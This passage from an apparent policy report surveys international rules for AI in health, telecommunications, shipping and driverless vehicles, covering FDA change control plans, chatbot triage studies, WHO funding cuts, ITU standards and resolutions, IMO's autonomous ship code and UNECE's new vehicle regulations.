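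The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The recommendations in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) are nonbinding, but an authorized plan limits what the manufacturer can change without a new application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

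Suppose the maker of the chest pain app expects it to do less well for women, because its first training data came mostly from men. The plan could work as follows, with illustrative figures:

1. The maker describes the change. It will retrain the software on more records from women, but the app will ask the same questions and sort patients into the same three groups.
2. It sets out the method. It will test the new version on patients whose records it did not use in training, and will release the version only if it is 95% confident that the app recognizes at least 90% of heart attacks as emergencies.
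3. It assesses the impact. Retraining might make the app worse for men, so the new version must pass the test separately for each sex.

If the new version recognizes 380 of 400 heart attacks in women, its measured rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%, so it passes for women. If the maker had tested only 40 cases and the app had recognized 38, the measured rate would still be 95%, but the interval would extend down to about 83% and the maker could not release the new version. Because the FDA fixes the pass mark beforehand, the maker cannot choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

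The plan does not cover every improvement. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new application. Our hypothetical maker would need one to offer the app for children or to have it recommend drugs, because either change would alter the intended use.

This method works well for AI whose maker controls the training, but poorly for an app built on another company's general-purpose model. The app's maker cannot describe changes that the model's developer has not announced, so it would need a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one. The developer of the general chatbot in the example can replace the model overnight without having to show any health regulator that the chatbot still recognizes a heart attack.

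### How people use health chatbots and how well they work

Many more people ask general chatbots about health than are likely to use a chest pain app. By OpenAI's own count, reported in January 2026, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, including diet and exercise as well as symptoms. In a June 2024 survey of 2,428 US adults by KFF, a health policy research organization, 17% said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice, a share that is probably higher now.

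The accuracy of the answers depends partly on who asks. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in Britain, who read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good and bad suggestions.

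The experiment used models from 2024. Today's are much more capable and may also be better at asking for missing details. But the experiment is still a strong reason not to judge a chatbot by its results on medical exam questions, because most of the loss of accuracy occurred in the conversation. It also gives some support to the view that little regulation is needed, since the chatbots did no worse than people's usual sources.

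Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. They took 60 cases written by clinicians, varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, and collected 960 answers. The product recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of all the emergencies in the test. It advised some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. Because the researchers used written cases, the 52% figure doesn't measure how often real users received dangerous advice. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

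Outside researchers produced these results after the public had started using the chatbot, whereas a regulator would have wanted results like these before approving a triage device.

### WHO after the US withdrawal

The United States, home to most developers of frontier models, is no longer a member of WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that the UN received formal notice that week. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

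After losing its largest donor, WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced the number of departments at its headquarters from 76 to 34 (林, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 2026). The same article, from the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, cites internal WHO documents obtained by Reuters that put layoffs and departures at 2,371, about a quarter of the 9,401 staff at the start of 2025. Other countries also reduced their contributions. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, called 2025 the hardest year in its history, but in September 2026 he denied that WHO was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti, *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет*, 2026).

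China has only partly filled the gap. It now pays the most in assessed contributions, the membership dues WHO calculates for each state, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an additional $500 million over five years, but seventeen months later 林 reported that there was still no record of specific payments.

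WHO has continued its work on AI despite the cuts, publishing new material in the autumn of 2026. It never had authority over American developers, so it lost none when the United States withdrew. Developers were free to ignore the guidance WHO issued in 2021, 2023 and 2024, when the United States was still a member. Technical cooperation on approved devices can continue because the FDA's place in the device regulators' forum does not depend on WHO membership.

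The greater loss is in what WHO could do next. If the Assembly adopted a regulation on diagnostic AI, a member that disliked it would have to opt out openly, but the United States no longer has to. Other countries could still write WHO's rules into law and enforce them as a condition for American companies to sell there. But this would depend on health ministries willing to restrict a popular chatbot, and WHO now has less money and fewer people to help them.

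## ITU and AI standards for telecommunications

The networks that carry a chatbot's answers to its users work partly because governments follow ITU's rules and companies follow its standards. ITU's binding powers over those networks mostly concern radio spectrum. Its work on AI consists of voluntary standards, training and conferences, and its members disagree about how much more it should do.

### A treaty on spectrum and a library of voluntary standards

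The Radio Regulations are a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses such as mobile phones, aviation and satellites. Governments revise it every three or four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference, and the next one is scheduled for the end of 2027 (ITU, 2026). Under the treaty, a company needs a government licence to run a transmitter. If a new station could interfere with another country's, the two governments generally have to coordinate first. ITU then records the frequency in a master register, which gives the station international recognition.

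A government that suffers interference can take the case to the Radio Regulations Board, which traced the jamming of satellite navigation to Russia. The Board cannot fine anyone, but most states comply because interference would disrupt their own phones and satellites if nobody respected the register.

These rules already apply to AI. If a phone company lets a neural network choose the channel and power of its masts, and the signal strays into a band reserved for aircraft, the state that licensed the company has to stop the interference. This duty is the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm caused the problem. Inspectors can measure the signal from outside without understanding the network. But the treaty does not apply to AI whose failures do not show up in a radio signal.

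A second binding text, the International Telecommunication Regulations, covers how national networks connect and exchange traffic. It would be a more natural place for a treaty rule on AI in networks. Governments last tried to revise it in Dubai in 2012, when more than 50 countries, including the United States and European states, rejected changes they thought would extend ITU's control to the internet, according to CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*. Few of those governments would want to reopen it for AI.

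ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but operators can require their suppliers to follow them. WTO rules also require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist.

The most successful Recommendations spread because products that don't comply with them do not work with other products. ITU's X.509, first published in 1988, defines the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a bank's website is genuine. No treaty requires anyone to use X.509, but other people's browsers would reject a certificate in a private format. A standard for testing AI lacks this advantage, because an operator that tests its traffic-forecasting model badly can still connect to every other network.

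### How members write a Recommendation

ITU's standardization sector divides its work among study groups, each responsible for a field such as security or future networks. According to the foreword to ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), an assembly that meets every four years sets the topics, and the study groups then produce Recommendations on them.

Drafting starts when a government or company submits a written contribution. A rapporteur, an expert appointed by the study group, runs meetings where engineers from operators, equipment makers and ministries work through the text. An editor revises it as further contributions arrive, until no serious objections remain. Companies have a large advantage at this stage because a draft advances only if somebody pays an engineer to keep working on it.

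ITU has two approval procedures. For most technical texts, the study group consents to a draft and ITU posts it for a four-week last call. If no member sends a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Texts with regulatory or policy implications go to governments for consultation. If at least 70% of those that reply support considering the text, the study group can approve it, provided no government at the meeting objects.

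A standard for moving data between parts of a network can take the first route, but one on how safe an AI system must be before an operator may use it would probably have to take the second, where a single delegation could block it.

### Inside a machine learning standard

Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, is a framework for using machine learning in 5G and later networks. It began in a focus group, a temporary group that non-members can also join. Focus groups cannot approve Recommendations, so the group sent its drafts to the study group on future networks.

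Y.3172 breaks a machine learning application into a chain of seven parts, which it calls a pipeline. Suppose an operator wants to save electricity at night by switching off spare channels at its base stations. One station has four channels, each able to carry 100 megabits per second. With illustrative figures, the pipeline would work as follows:

1. The source produces the data. The station reports its traffic every fifteen minutes.
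2. The collector gathers these reports from the station and its neighbors.
3. The preprocessor cleans them, for instance by filling the gap where a station failed to report.
4. The model forecasts that the station will need 120 megabits per second in the next hour.
5. The policy node applies the operator's own limits. This operator wants 50% more capacity than the forecast, or 180 megabits, so two channels are enough.
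6. The distributor sends the resulting instruction to the right equipment.
7. The sink carries it out, by switching off the other two channels.

If customers then need 230 megabits, the two remaining channels can carry only 200, and some connections will slow down or fail. Y.3172 therefore adds a sandbox, separate from the live network, where the operator can train and test a model before using it. An orchestrator sets up the pipeline, monitors the model's performance and can replace the model.

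The policy node, much like the run-time monitor in the runway example, checks a model's output before it takes effect. But an aviation regulator examines the monitor, whereas under Y.3172 the operator chooses its own limits. The Recommendation sets no minimum forecast accuracy or margin of spare capacity, and it does not assign responsibility if an emergency call fails because the model switched off a channel. Its main use is to let an operator buy the model from one supplier and the collector from another. Even the features it marks as required are mandatory only for a company that wants to claim conformity.

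A companion standard from 2020, Y.3173, grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the system does. It applies the scale separately to five tasks: working out what the operator wants, collecting data, analyzing the data, deciding and acting. At every level, people must be able to intervene, and their instructions take priority over the system's, which is the closest either standard comes to a safety rule. The scale resembles EASA's levels for aviation, but EASA uses its levels to decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide, and no authority uses Y.3173 that way.

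Most of the detailed design of a mobile network also comes from outside ITU. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies in which companies do most of the work, writes the specifications that phones and base stations follow, and its 5G design has included a function for data analytics since 2018. An equipment maker that had to choose between ITU's Y.3172 and 3GPP's specifications would follow 3GPP, because its customers' other equipment does. Y.3172 is probably more useful as a common vocabulary than as a design to build from.

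### Networks, agents and artificial media

ITU has published or is preparing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The total includes drafts and background papers as well as finished standards, so companies can apply only some of these documents today.

This work centers on network automation. Study groups are writing standards for using AI to manage networks, balance traffic between routes, test equipment and predict call quality. Other groups study how AI could help governments monitor who is using which radio frequency. Nearly all of this work is meant to help operators use AI well. A new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning could be more useful to a regulator, because an operator that measures its models' errors can report them.

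ITU's security group has started working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users with little supervision. If a company's agent orders extra capacity from a phone network, the operator needs to know whose agent it is, what it may buy and how to cancel its authority. In July 2026, ITU announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI, which will work on digital identity for agents (*ITU's AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026)). This is similar to ITU's earlier work on X.509 certificates. The group is also supposed to ensure that agents remain trustworthy throughout their lifecycle, which is much harder because a certificate can prove who runs an agent but not that the agent will behave as it should.

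ITU and its partners have released two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video made with AI. Standards in this field cover several techniques. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. An image generator can hide a watermark in the pixels. If a picture has neither, detection software can estimate whether it is artificial.

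Common formats help because a news website can only check signatures it can read. They work best when the producer cooperates, since a screenshot can remove the signed record and someone running a downloaded model may be able to switch off its watermark. A missing record therefore proves little, particularly while most genuine pictures also lack one. ITU's two papers inform regulators and engineers about these techniques but do not require platforms or developers to adopt them.

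### Resolution 214 and the Doha conference

ITU's members define its role in AI through resolutions at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. The main resolution on AI is *Resolution 214* (2022), adopted in Bucharest. It directs ITU, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and to foster networks on which others can deploy AI. In practice, the first of these means using AI to make networks more efficient.

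The resolution also recognizes WHO's role in electronic health services and the Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) role in agriculture, and notes that UNESCO, the OECD and others are working on AI principles and standards. It does not contain the words "safety", "ethics" or "regulation".

One clause, much wider than the rest, requires ITU's Secretary-General to keep working with other agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, for example through AI for Good, ITU's program of AI conferences and projects. Sustainable development covers nearly everything the UN does, so ITU could work on AI for farming or disaster relief under the resolution.

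ITU has used this freedom. The Secretary-General's report of 30 March 2026 describes an inventory of more than 100 AI activities, which ITU's staff assessed to decide whether to expand, maintain or end each one. They include an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, which ITU is developing with FAO, and a map of where people in 33 countries can't be reached by mobile disaster alerts. ITU also helps run the secretariat of the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. The report says resources must keep pace with this growth and the secretariat has asked for more funding.

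ITU's members had meanwhile adopted Resolution 101 on AI at the standardization sector's 2024 assembly in New Delhi. An Asia-Pacific proposal, APT's *New Res (AI)*, had a nearly identical title that also included the words "safety and trustworthiness". The adopted title omits those words, which suggests that members found it easier to agree on AI for telecommunications than on safety. In Baku in 2025, Egypt won consensus for a resolution on technical assistance after 12 formal sessions, iAfrica reported. The resolution directs ITU's development sector to help countries and sets no rules for companies, although iAfrica called it a "binding recommendation".

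The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Governments had submitted six proposals to amend Resolution 214. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary published a week before the conference, describes five of them as modest, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

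Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The missing signatures should have little effect on the AI resolution, because a resolution directs ITU's own work and does not need every state's acceptance.

Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the agreed priorities, which include secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries that want to build AI skills. Most of this is close to what ITU was already doing under the 2022 resolution, although Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes it as an expansion of ITU's work on AI.

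The published priorities still use the term "AI", so members do not seem to have adopted the American name. The priorities do not show whether members accepted any limit on governance or ethics work. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day of the conference but restricted them to authorized users, so outsiders could not compare the new text with the old one.

### Disagreement over ITU's role

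Supporters of a wider role want ITU to deal with the ethics and safety of AI as well as its technical connections. TelecomTV's *ITU lays 'solid foundation for our digital future' at WTSA-24* (2024) reports a call at the New Delhi assembly for members to strengthen ITU's remit over standards for ethical AI. The contacts for the Asia-Pacific proposal on safety were from China, India, Malaysia and Iran.

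ITU appeals to such countries because every member state has a vote, whereas most of them have no seat in the OECD, and because it offers practical help to governments with few AI specialists. There is also a technical case for ITU's involvement. As operators put AI into the equipment that carries emergency calls, the reliability of a network becomes harder to separate from the safety of its AI.

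Business groups accept part of this case. USCIB, which represents American companies in international policy debates, supported the 2022 resolution because it focused on making networks more efficient and widening access to them, work that USCIB considered within ITU's competence. But USCIB feared that a poorly defined AI program would stifle innovation and favor some technologies over others.

The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) likewise supports studies of AI within ITU's technical remit if they do not duplicate work elsewhere. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, is also concerned that companies and civil society groups can attend a Plenipotentiary Conference only as observers, without a vote, while the bodies that develop internet standards are open to anyone. This concern applies more to policy than to technical standards,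 since companies help write ITU's Recommendations.

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, made a more political argument in April 2026, warning that authoritarian governments would use the Doha conference to expand ITU's remit and start negotiations on a treaty with global AI rules. The concern about standards has some basis. In the late 2010s, Chinese companies proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, and critics feared that poorer countries would adopt them as policy without much debate about surveillance. But if CircleID is right that the other five proposals on Resolution 214 were modest, the push for AI rules did not come through that resolution.

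The American position has changed. In 2022 the United States and Canada jointly proposed one of the drafts that led to Resolution 214, and American diplomats wanted ITU to work on AI within telecommunications. By 2026 the US government objected to international AI governance in general. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced the new name (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

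The 2022 argument for a narrow mandate is stronger than the 2026 argument for a ban. ITU has no particular expertise in medical ethics or employment law, and other organizations already work on both. But ITU's governance work is largely advice that countries can decline. Its course on AI governance, for example, drew participants from 33 countries to its first session in Geneva and helps them draft five-year plans for their own governments. A ban could end such help, and it would not free American companies from any binding rules, because ITU has none on AI.

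The ban would also be hard to apply to technical work. A standard that lets an operator cancel an agent's authority is a security measure, but it also determines who controls the agent, so a delegation that wanted to stop the work could call it governance.

CEPA had advised Washington to build coalitions and not to reject words or concepts reflexively, because one country cannot win a decision at ITU alone. The United States does not seem to have followed that advice when it tried to rename the subject. Its attempt to keep ITU's treaties unchanged was more likely to succeed. It told the conference that members could change ITU's direction more efficiently through resolutions, and the Internet Society had not expected any amendments. Relying on resolutions partly suits both sides, because it prevents ITU from gaining new legal powers over AI while letting a majority expand its programs every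 four years.

### AI for Good and the shared standards database

ITU's most visible work on AI is AI for Good, which it has run since 2017 and now organizes with more than 50 UN partners. The July 2026 summit in Geneva, together with a UN forum on digital development, drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. A small country's telecoms regulator can meet developers, other regulators and possible funders there in one week. This partly addresses Cihon and colleagues' concern about governments that cannot follow every forum. AI for Good also runs training programs and competitions, and provides researchers with computing power and data.

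Attendance at the summit is a poor measure of results. A ministry may find a flood-warning tool there and still lack the money or data to use it. ITU counted 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2025, up from 406 the year before, which shows more activity but not how many projects worked.

The summit creates no obligations. A company can demonstrate a product in Geneva without letting anyone test it, and ITU cannot demand a correction if the product later fails. ITU also needs the companies' goodwill. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chairs the new AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. The consulting firm Deloitte helped prepare AI for Good's 2025 impact report. Such partnerships bring in expertise and publicity, but they make ITU unlikely to criticize the industry.

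ITU, ISO and IEC share a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, which also covers IEEE's standards. A regulator writing rules for AI in phone networks can search it for existing definitions and test methods, and an engineer can check whether another body has already started on the same problem. That could reduce duplication, one of the Internet Society's main worries about ITU's work on AI.

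A listing does not show that a standard is good, compatible with the others on the list, or followed by any company. The four organizations can still publish competing standards. ITU provides most of its Recommendations for free, but ISO and IEC generally charge for their standards, so a poorly funded regulator may be unable to afford the standard it needs. ITU, ISO and IEC also hold an annual summit on AI standards, which adopted a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. The statement may help their committees cooperate, but a government that wants an operator to meet any of the 800 documents still has to write it into a law, licence or contract.

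## International rules for autonomous ships and self-driving cars

In May 2026 IMO adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships, and in June UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles. ICAO and ITU have not adopted rules for machines that steer themselves. The ship code will stay voluntary until at least 2032, while the main vehicle regulation will bind the countries that apply it and require them to accept each other's approvals.

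### From a treaty review to a code for ships

IMO began by reviewing its existing treaties. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the IMO committees for safety, legal matters and port formalities each started a review in 2018 to identify provisions that a ship with a small crew or none could not meet. Many provisions rely on somebody on board to keep a lookout, fight a fire or rescue a person from the water. In June 2019 the safety committee approved interim guidelines for trials, under which a test ship should be at least as safe as the treaties require (IMO's *Autonomous shipping*).

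Haynes Boone's *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS Code* lists the four degrees of autonomy that the reviewers used to classify ships. A first-degree ship has a crew and some automated processes. A second-degree ship is controlled remotely with seafarers on board, a third-degree ship is controlled remotely without them, and a fourth-degree ship is fully autonomous. According to Haynes Boone, IMO's correspondence group on autonomous ships was due to consider what "master" should mean and whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer.

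The finished text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees of autonomy. A crew might take a ship out of harbor, software might steer it across open water, and an operator on land might bring it into port, so a single label would be wrong for much of the voyage. The owner must therefore state which functions are autonomous or remote in each phase, and who supervises them. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and applies only where the flag state, the country that registers the ship, finds the existing treaties impracticable or insufficient.

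### Goals, envelopes and fallback states

The third part of the code consists of goal-based standards, which set the result but not the technical means. The goal for navigation is that it be safe. One requirement under this goal is that people can override the navigation system, and the override should be immediate, easy to use and independent of that system. The shipbuilder decides how to achieve this. The benchmark throughout is the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship.

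This form should stay useful for a long time, because IMO does not have to amend the code for every new sensor. But it leaves a lot to the judgment of the official who reviews the design. For example, the code calls for software that is transparent and explainable in all its decisions, but it includes no measurable test of either quality. The runway detector showed how hard it is to explain a neural network.

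Each ship needs an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely, including the area, the weather, the traffic and the quality of its radio links. Suppose that a crewless container ship has a satellite link and a mobile phone link to its control center, and that its envelope requires at least one of them. With illustrative details, the code would work like this:

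1. The phone link fails. The ship is now in a degraded state but still within its envelope, so it continues.
2. The satellite link fails too. The ship has left its envelope and has to enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as slowing down and anchoring clear of the shipping lane.
3. The anchor does not hold. The ship has gone beyond its fallback state, and the company activates a contingency plan, perhaps by sending a tug.

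The flag state, or an organization it recognizes, surveys the ship and issues a safety certificate. It can first issue a provisional certificate for trials in a set area and period. The control center needs its own certificate for every ship it operates. A major software update can require another survey, and the certificate lapses if the ship changes flag. Shipowners can largely choose where to register, so without this last rule an owner could get a certificate from a lenient country and keep it after re-registering the ship in a more respected one.

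The code is technology neutral, and IMO still has no standard for AI in ships' equipment. Austria and other states argued in May that IMO urgently needed one for navigation and radio systems. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, some delegates thought it was too early to start this work at the next meeting, while others noted that ships already use AI widely. The committee invited a proposal for a voluntary instrument at a future session.

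### The master and the remote operator

Every ship under the code has a human master, whatever is steering it. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and a new one needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master has to approve the route even when software plans it.

The master may work from the control center unless anyone is on board, in which case the master should be too. Read literally, this conflicts with the chapter on rescue, which says that people a ship picks up at sea should have shelter and a way to talk to the control center. A crewless ship that rescued people would have them on board without a master.

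Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote operation. They must always be ready to take over from the software. This is hard after hours of watching an uneventful screen, so the code asks companies to design the work to keep operators attentive. A center may run several ships, and adding one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind its approval.

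IMO let each flag state decide whether the convention's rules on training and watchkeeping apply to jobs in a control center, and whether to treat the center as an extension of the ship's bridge. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience to decide the second question. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would protect the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, whose jobs might disappear.

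### The step from voluntary to mandatory

The code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, through a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It expects that version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the earlier date but accepted that it might have to revisit it.

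During the voluntary years, which IMO calls an experience-building phase, governments are meant to report how the code works in practice. But the working group ran out of time in May and did not discuss how to organize the reporting. The committee meets again on 14–18 December 2026 (IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026)), and by then the code will have been in use for five months without an agreed way to collect data on it. Little information has been lost, because few crewless ships are sailing yet. A trial program in Japan, one of the larger ones, has four ships and two control centers.

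Until the code becomes mandatory, a certificate issued under it has limited value abroad. One state reminded the committee of its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A shipowner who wants to sail an autonomous ship between two countries should expect to negotiate with both.

### The case a car maker has to make

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two parallel sets of rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The second is a Global Technical Regulation for countries with a different approval system. It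 took roughly ten years to finalize, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

Neither text sets a single score that a vehicle must reach. One reason is that the obvious score, deaths per mile, is impractical. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. By the formula from the aviation example, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate, and it might have to start counting again after a large software update.

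The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its robotaxi will avoid a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars at night. It could simulate the scene thousands of times with different speeds, clothing and rain, then repeat some of the scenes on a test track with a dummy. If the car stops two meters short in the simulation but hits the dummy on the track, the simulator is wrong and there is little reason to trust its other results. Tests on public roads come last and may reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. The rules require all three kinds of testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

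The authority also examines the company. Each manufacturer needs a safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, checking suppliers' work, controlling software changes and acting on problems for as long as the vehicles are in use. Examining the company makes sense because the product changes after sale. An inspector cannot repeat every simulation, but can check whether an engineer who reported a fault got an answer.

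Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, record data on automated driving and report safety events to the authorities. According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), this should give public bodies much better data. Such reporting depends on the company's honesty. Cruise, the company that lost its license, admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report with the US federal regulator about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Data recorders help because investigators can compare the company's account with what the car stored.

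The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and the authority has to find the gaps. Two competent authorities could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, reasonably calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

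WP.29 also had to deal with older rules that assume a driver. The regulation on mirrors, for example, exists so that a driver can see behind the car. By June 2026, expert groups had drafted 92 amendments across 88 existing Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The groups concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own vehicle categories.

### Two agreements, only one with mutual recognition

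Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 agreement that works by type approval. A national authority tests a car model, or has a laboratory test it, and approves it before sale. The EU, Japan, Britain and every other party that applies the Regulation must accept that approval without repeating the tests, so a car maker needs only one. A country can decline to apply a particular Regulation, and it can stop sales of vehicles that do not match their approval. National traffic law still determines where a car may drive itself.

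As in aviation, mutual recognition makes a strict authority depend on the least careful one. This is a small risk for headlamp regulations, because any authority can measure the beam. But assessing a safety case requires judgement, so a manufacturer has reason to seek an authority with few specialists and many other applications to process.

The United States, China, Canada and India are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They belong to a 1998 agreement that produces Global Technical Regulations but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. Mutual recognition would hardly be possible, since the United States does not approve cars before sale. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must begin the process of adopting it into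 national law, but does not have to complete that process or keep every detail of the text. At a meeting on the drafts, one delegate described a national regulation that followed the global text and added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

American and Chinese companies can still use the 1958 system by applying to an authority in a member country, as Tesla has long done in the Netherlands. They can then sell the approved car in other member countries. The approval has no legal force at home, although the company can reuse much of the evidence there. It also gives foreign manufacturers no automatic right to sell driverless cars in the United States or China, where many of the leading robotaxi companies are based.

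Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object after the UN formally notifies them of a new Regulation, so No. 185 could enter into force around the beginning of 2027 at the earliest. Under the same process, an earlier Regulation on automated lane keeping was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021. The Global Technical Regulation has no such waiting period, but it has no effect on the road until a country writes it into law.

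### What a general-purpose model lacks

A sector body can oversee an autonomous machine if it knows which machine it has approved and where it may operate, if some authority can refuse approval, and if accidents leave a record. Ships and cars largely meet these conditions, but a general-purpose model only partly meets the first and barely meets the others.

A ship's certificate identifies the hull and comes with a record of the ship's functions and the centers allowed to control it. A developer could identify a model's weights just as precisely. But the system people use also includes the tools, instructions and data connected to the model, and a hospital or airline can change these in an afternoon while the weights stay the same.

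The most serious difference is that a general-purpose model has no defined operating environment. A ship can detect that it is leaving its operating envelope by measuring wind and signal strength. The limits on a general-purpose model mostly concern what its users intend, which Narayanan and Kapoor point out the model cannot detect. The closest thing it has to a fallback state is refusing to answer, which works only if the model recognizes that it should refuse the request. A ship can usually anchor safely, but an AI agent may have no safe way to stop partway through a long task, such as transferring patient records.

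IMO can ask whether an autonomous ship is as safe as one with a crew, and a vehicle authority can compare a robotaxi with a careful driver. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and plans deliveries has no single human counterpart, so it is also unclear what a regulator would compare it with.

No international agreement gives any authority the power to approve general-purpose AI models. If governments created such an authority, the requirement for a safety management system would be the easiest part of the vehicle rules to copy, because an auditor can check how a developer tests, changes and monitors its models without listing all their uses. The requirement for a complete safety case would be much harder to copy, because a safety case has to show that a system is safe under specified conditions, and those are hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

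An accident record for chatbots would be difficult to compile even with an authority in place. A collision happens at a known time to a known vehicle, and IMO's code requires ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the software decided. Bad advice from a chatbot may harm someone weeks later, and the doctor who treats the patient may never learn where the advice came from. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but only the hospital knows the outcome. If the patient used a downloaded model on a home computer, the developer has no record of the conversation either.

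## One general-purpose model used in hospitals, aircraft and networks

A failure is even harder to trace when tools in several sectors use the same model. In a hypothetical example, a developer in California sells access to a general-purpose model, and three European software companies build products on it. A clinic in Portugal uses one product to turn conversations with patients into medical notes. An airline in Ireland uses another to help its dispatchers plan flights. A network operator in Poland uses the third, an agent that diagnoses and repairs faults.

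One night the developer updates the model to give shorter answers, and the new version sometimes leaves out exceptions. At the clinic, a note says that a patient tolerates antibiotics but omits "except penicillin". A nurse who remembers the patient stops the prescription. The airline's assistant proposes an alternate airport in case a flight cannot land at its destination, but doesn't mention that the alternate closes at 11 p.m. The flight has to divert after 11 and lands at a third airport with little fuel to spare. The network operator's agent restarts a router without first rerouting emergency calls, which fail in one town for twenty minutes.

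ICAO, WHO and ITU have no power over the developer of a general-purpose model. EU law is a better test because it has binding rules for both models and the products that companies build on them.

### The two layers of the EU's AI Act

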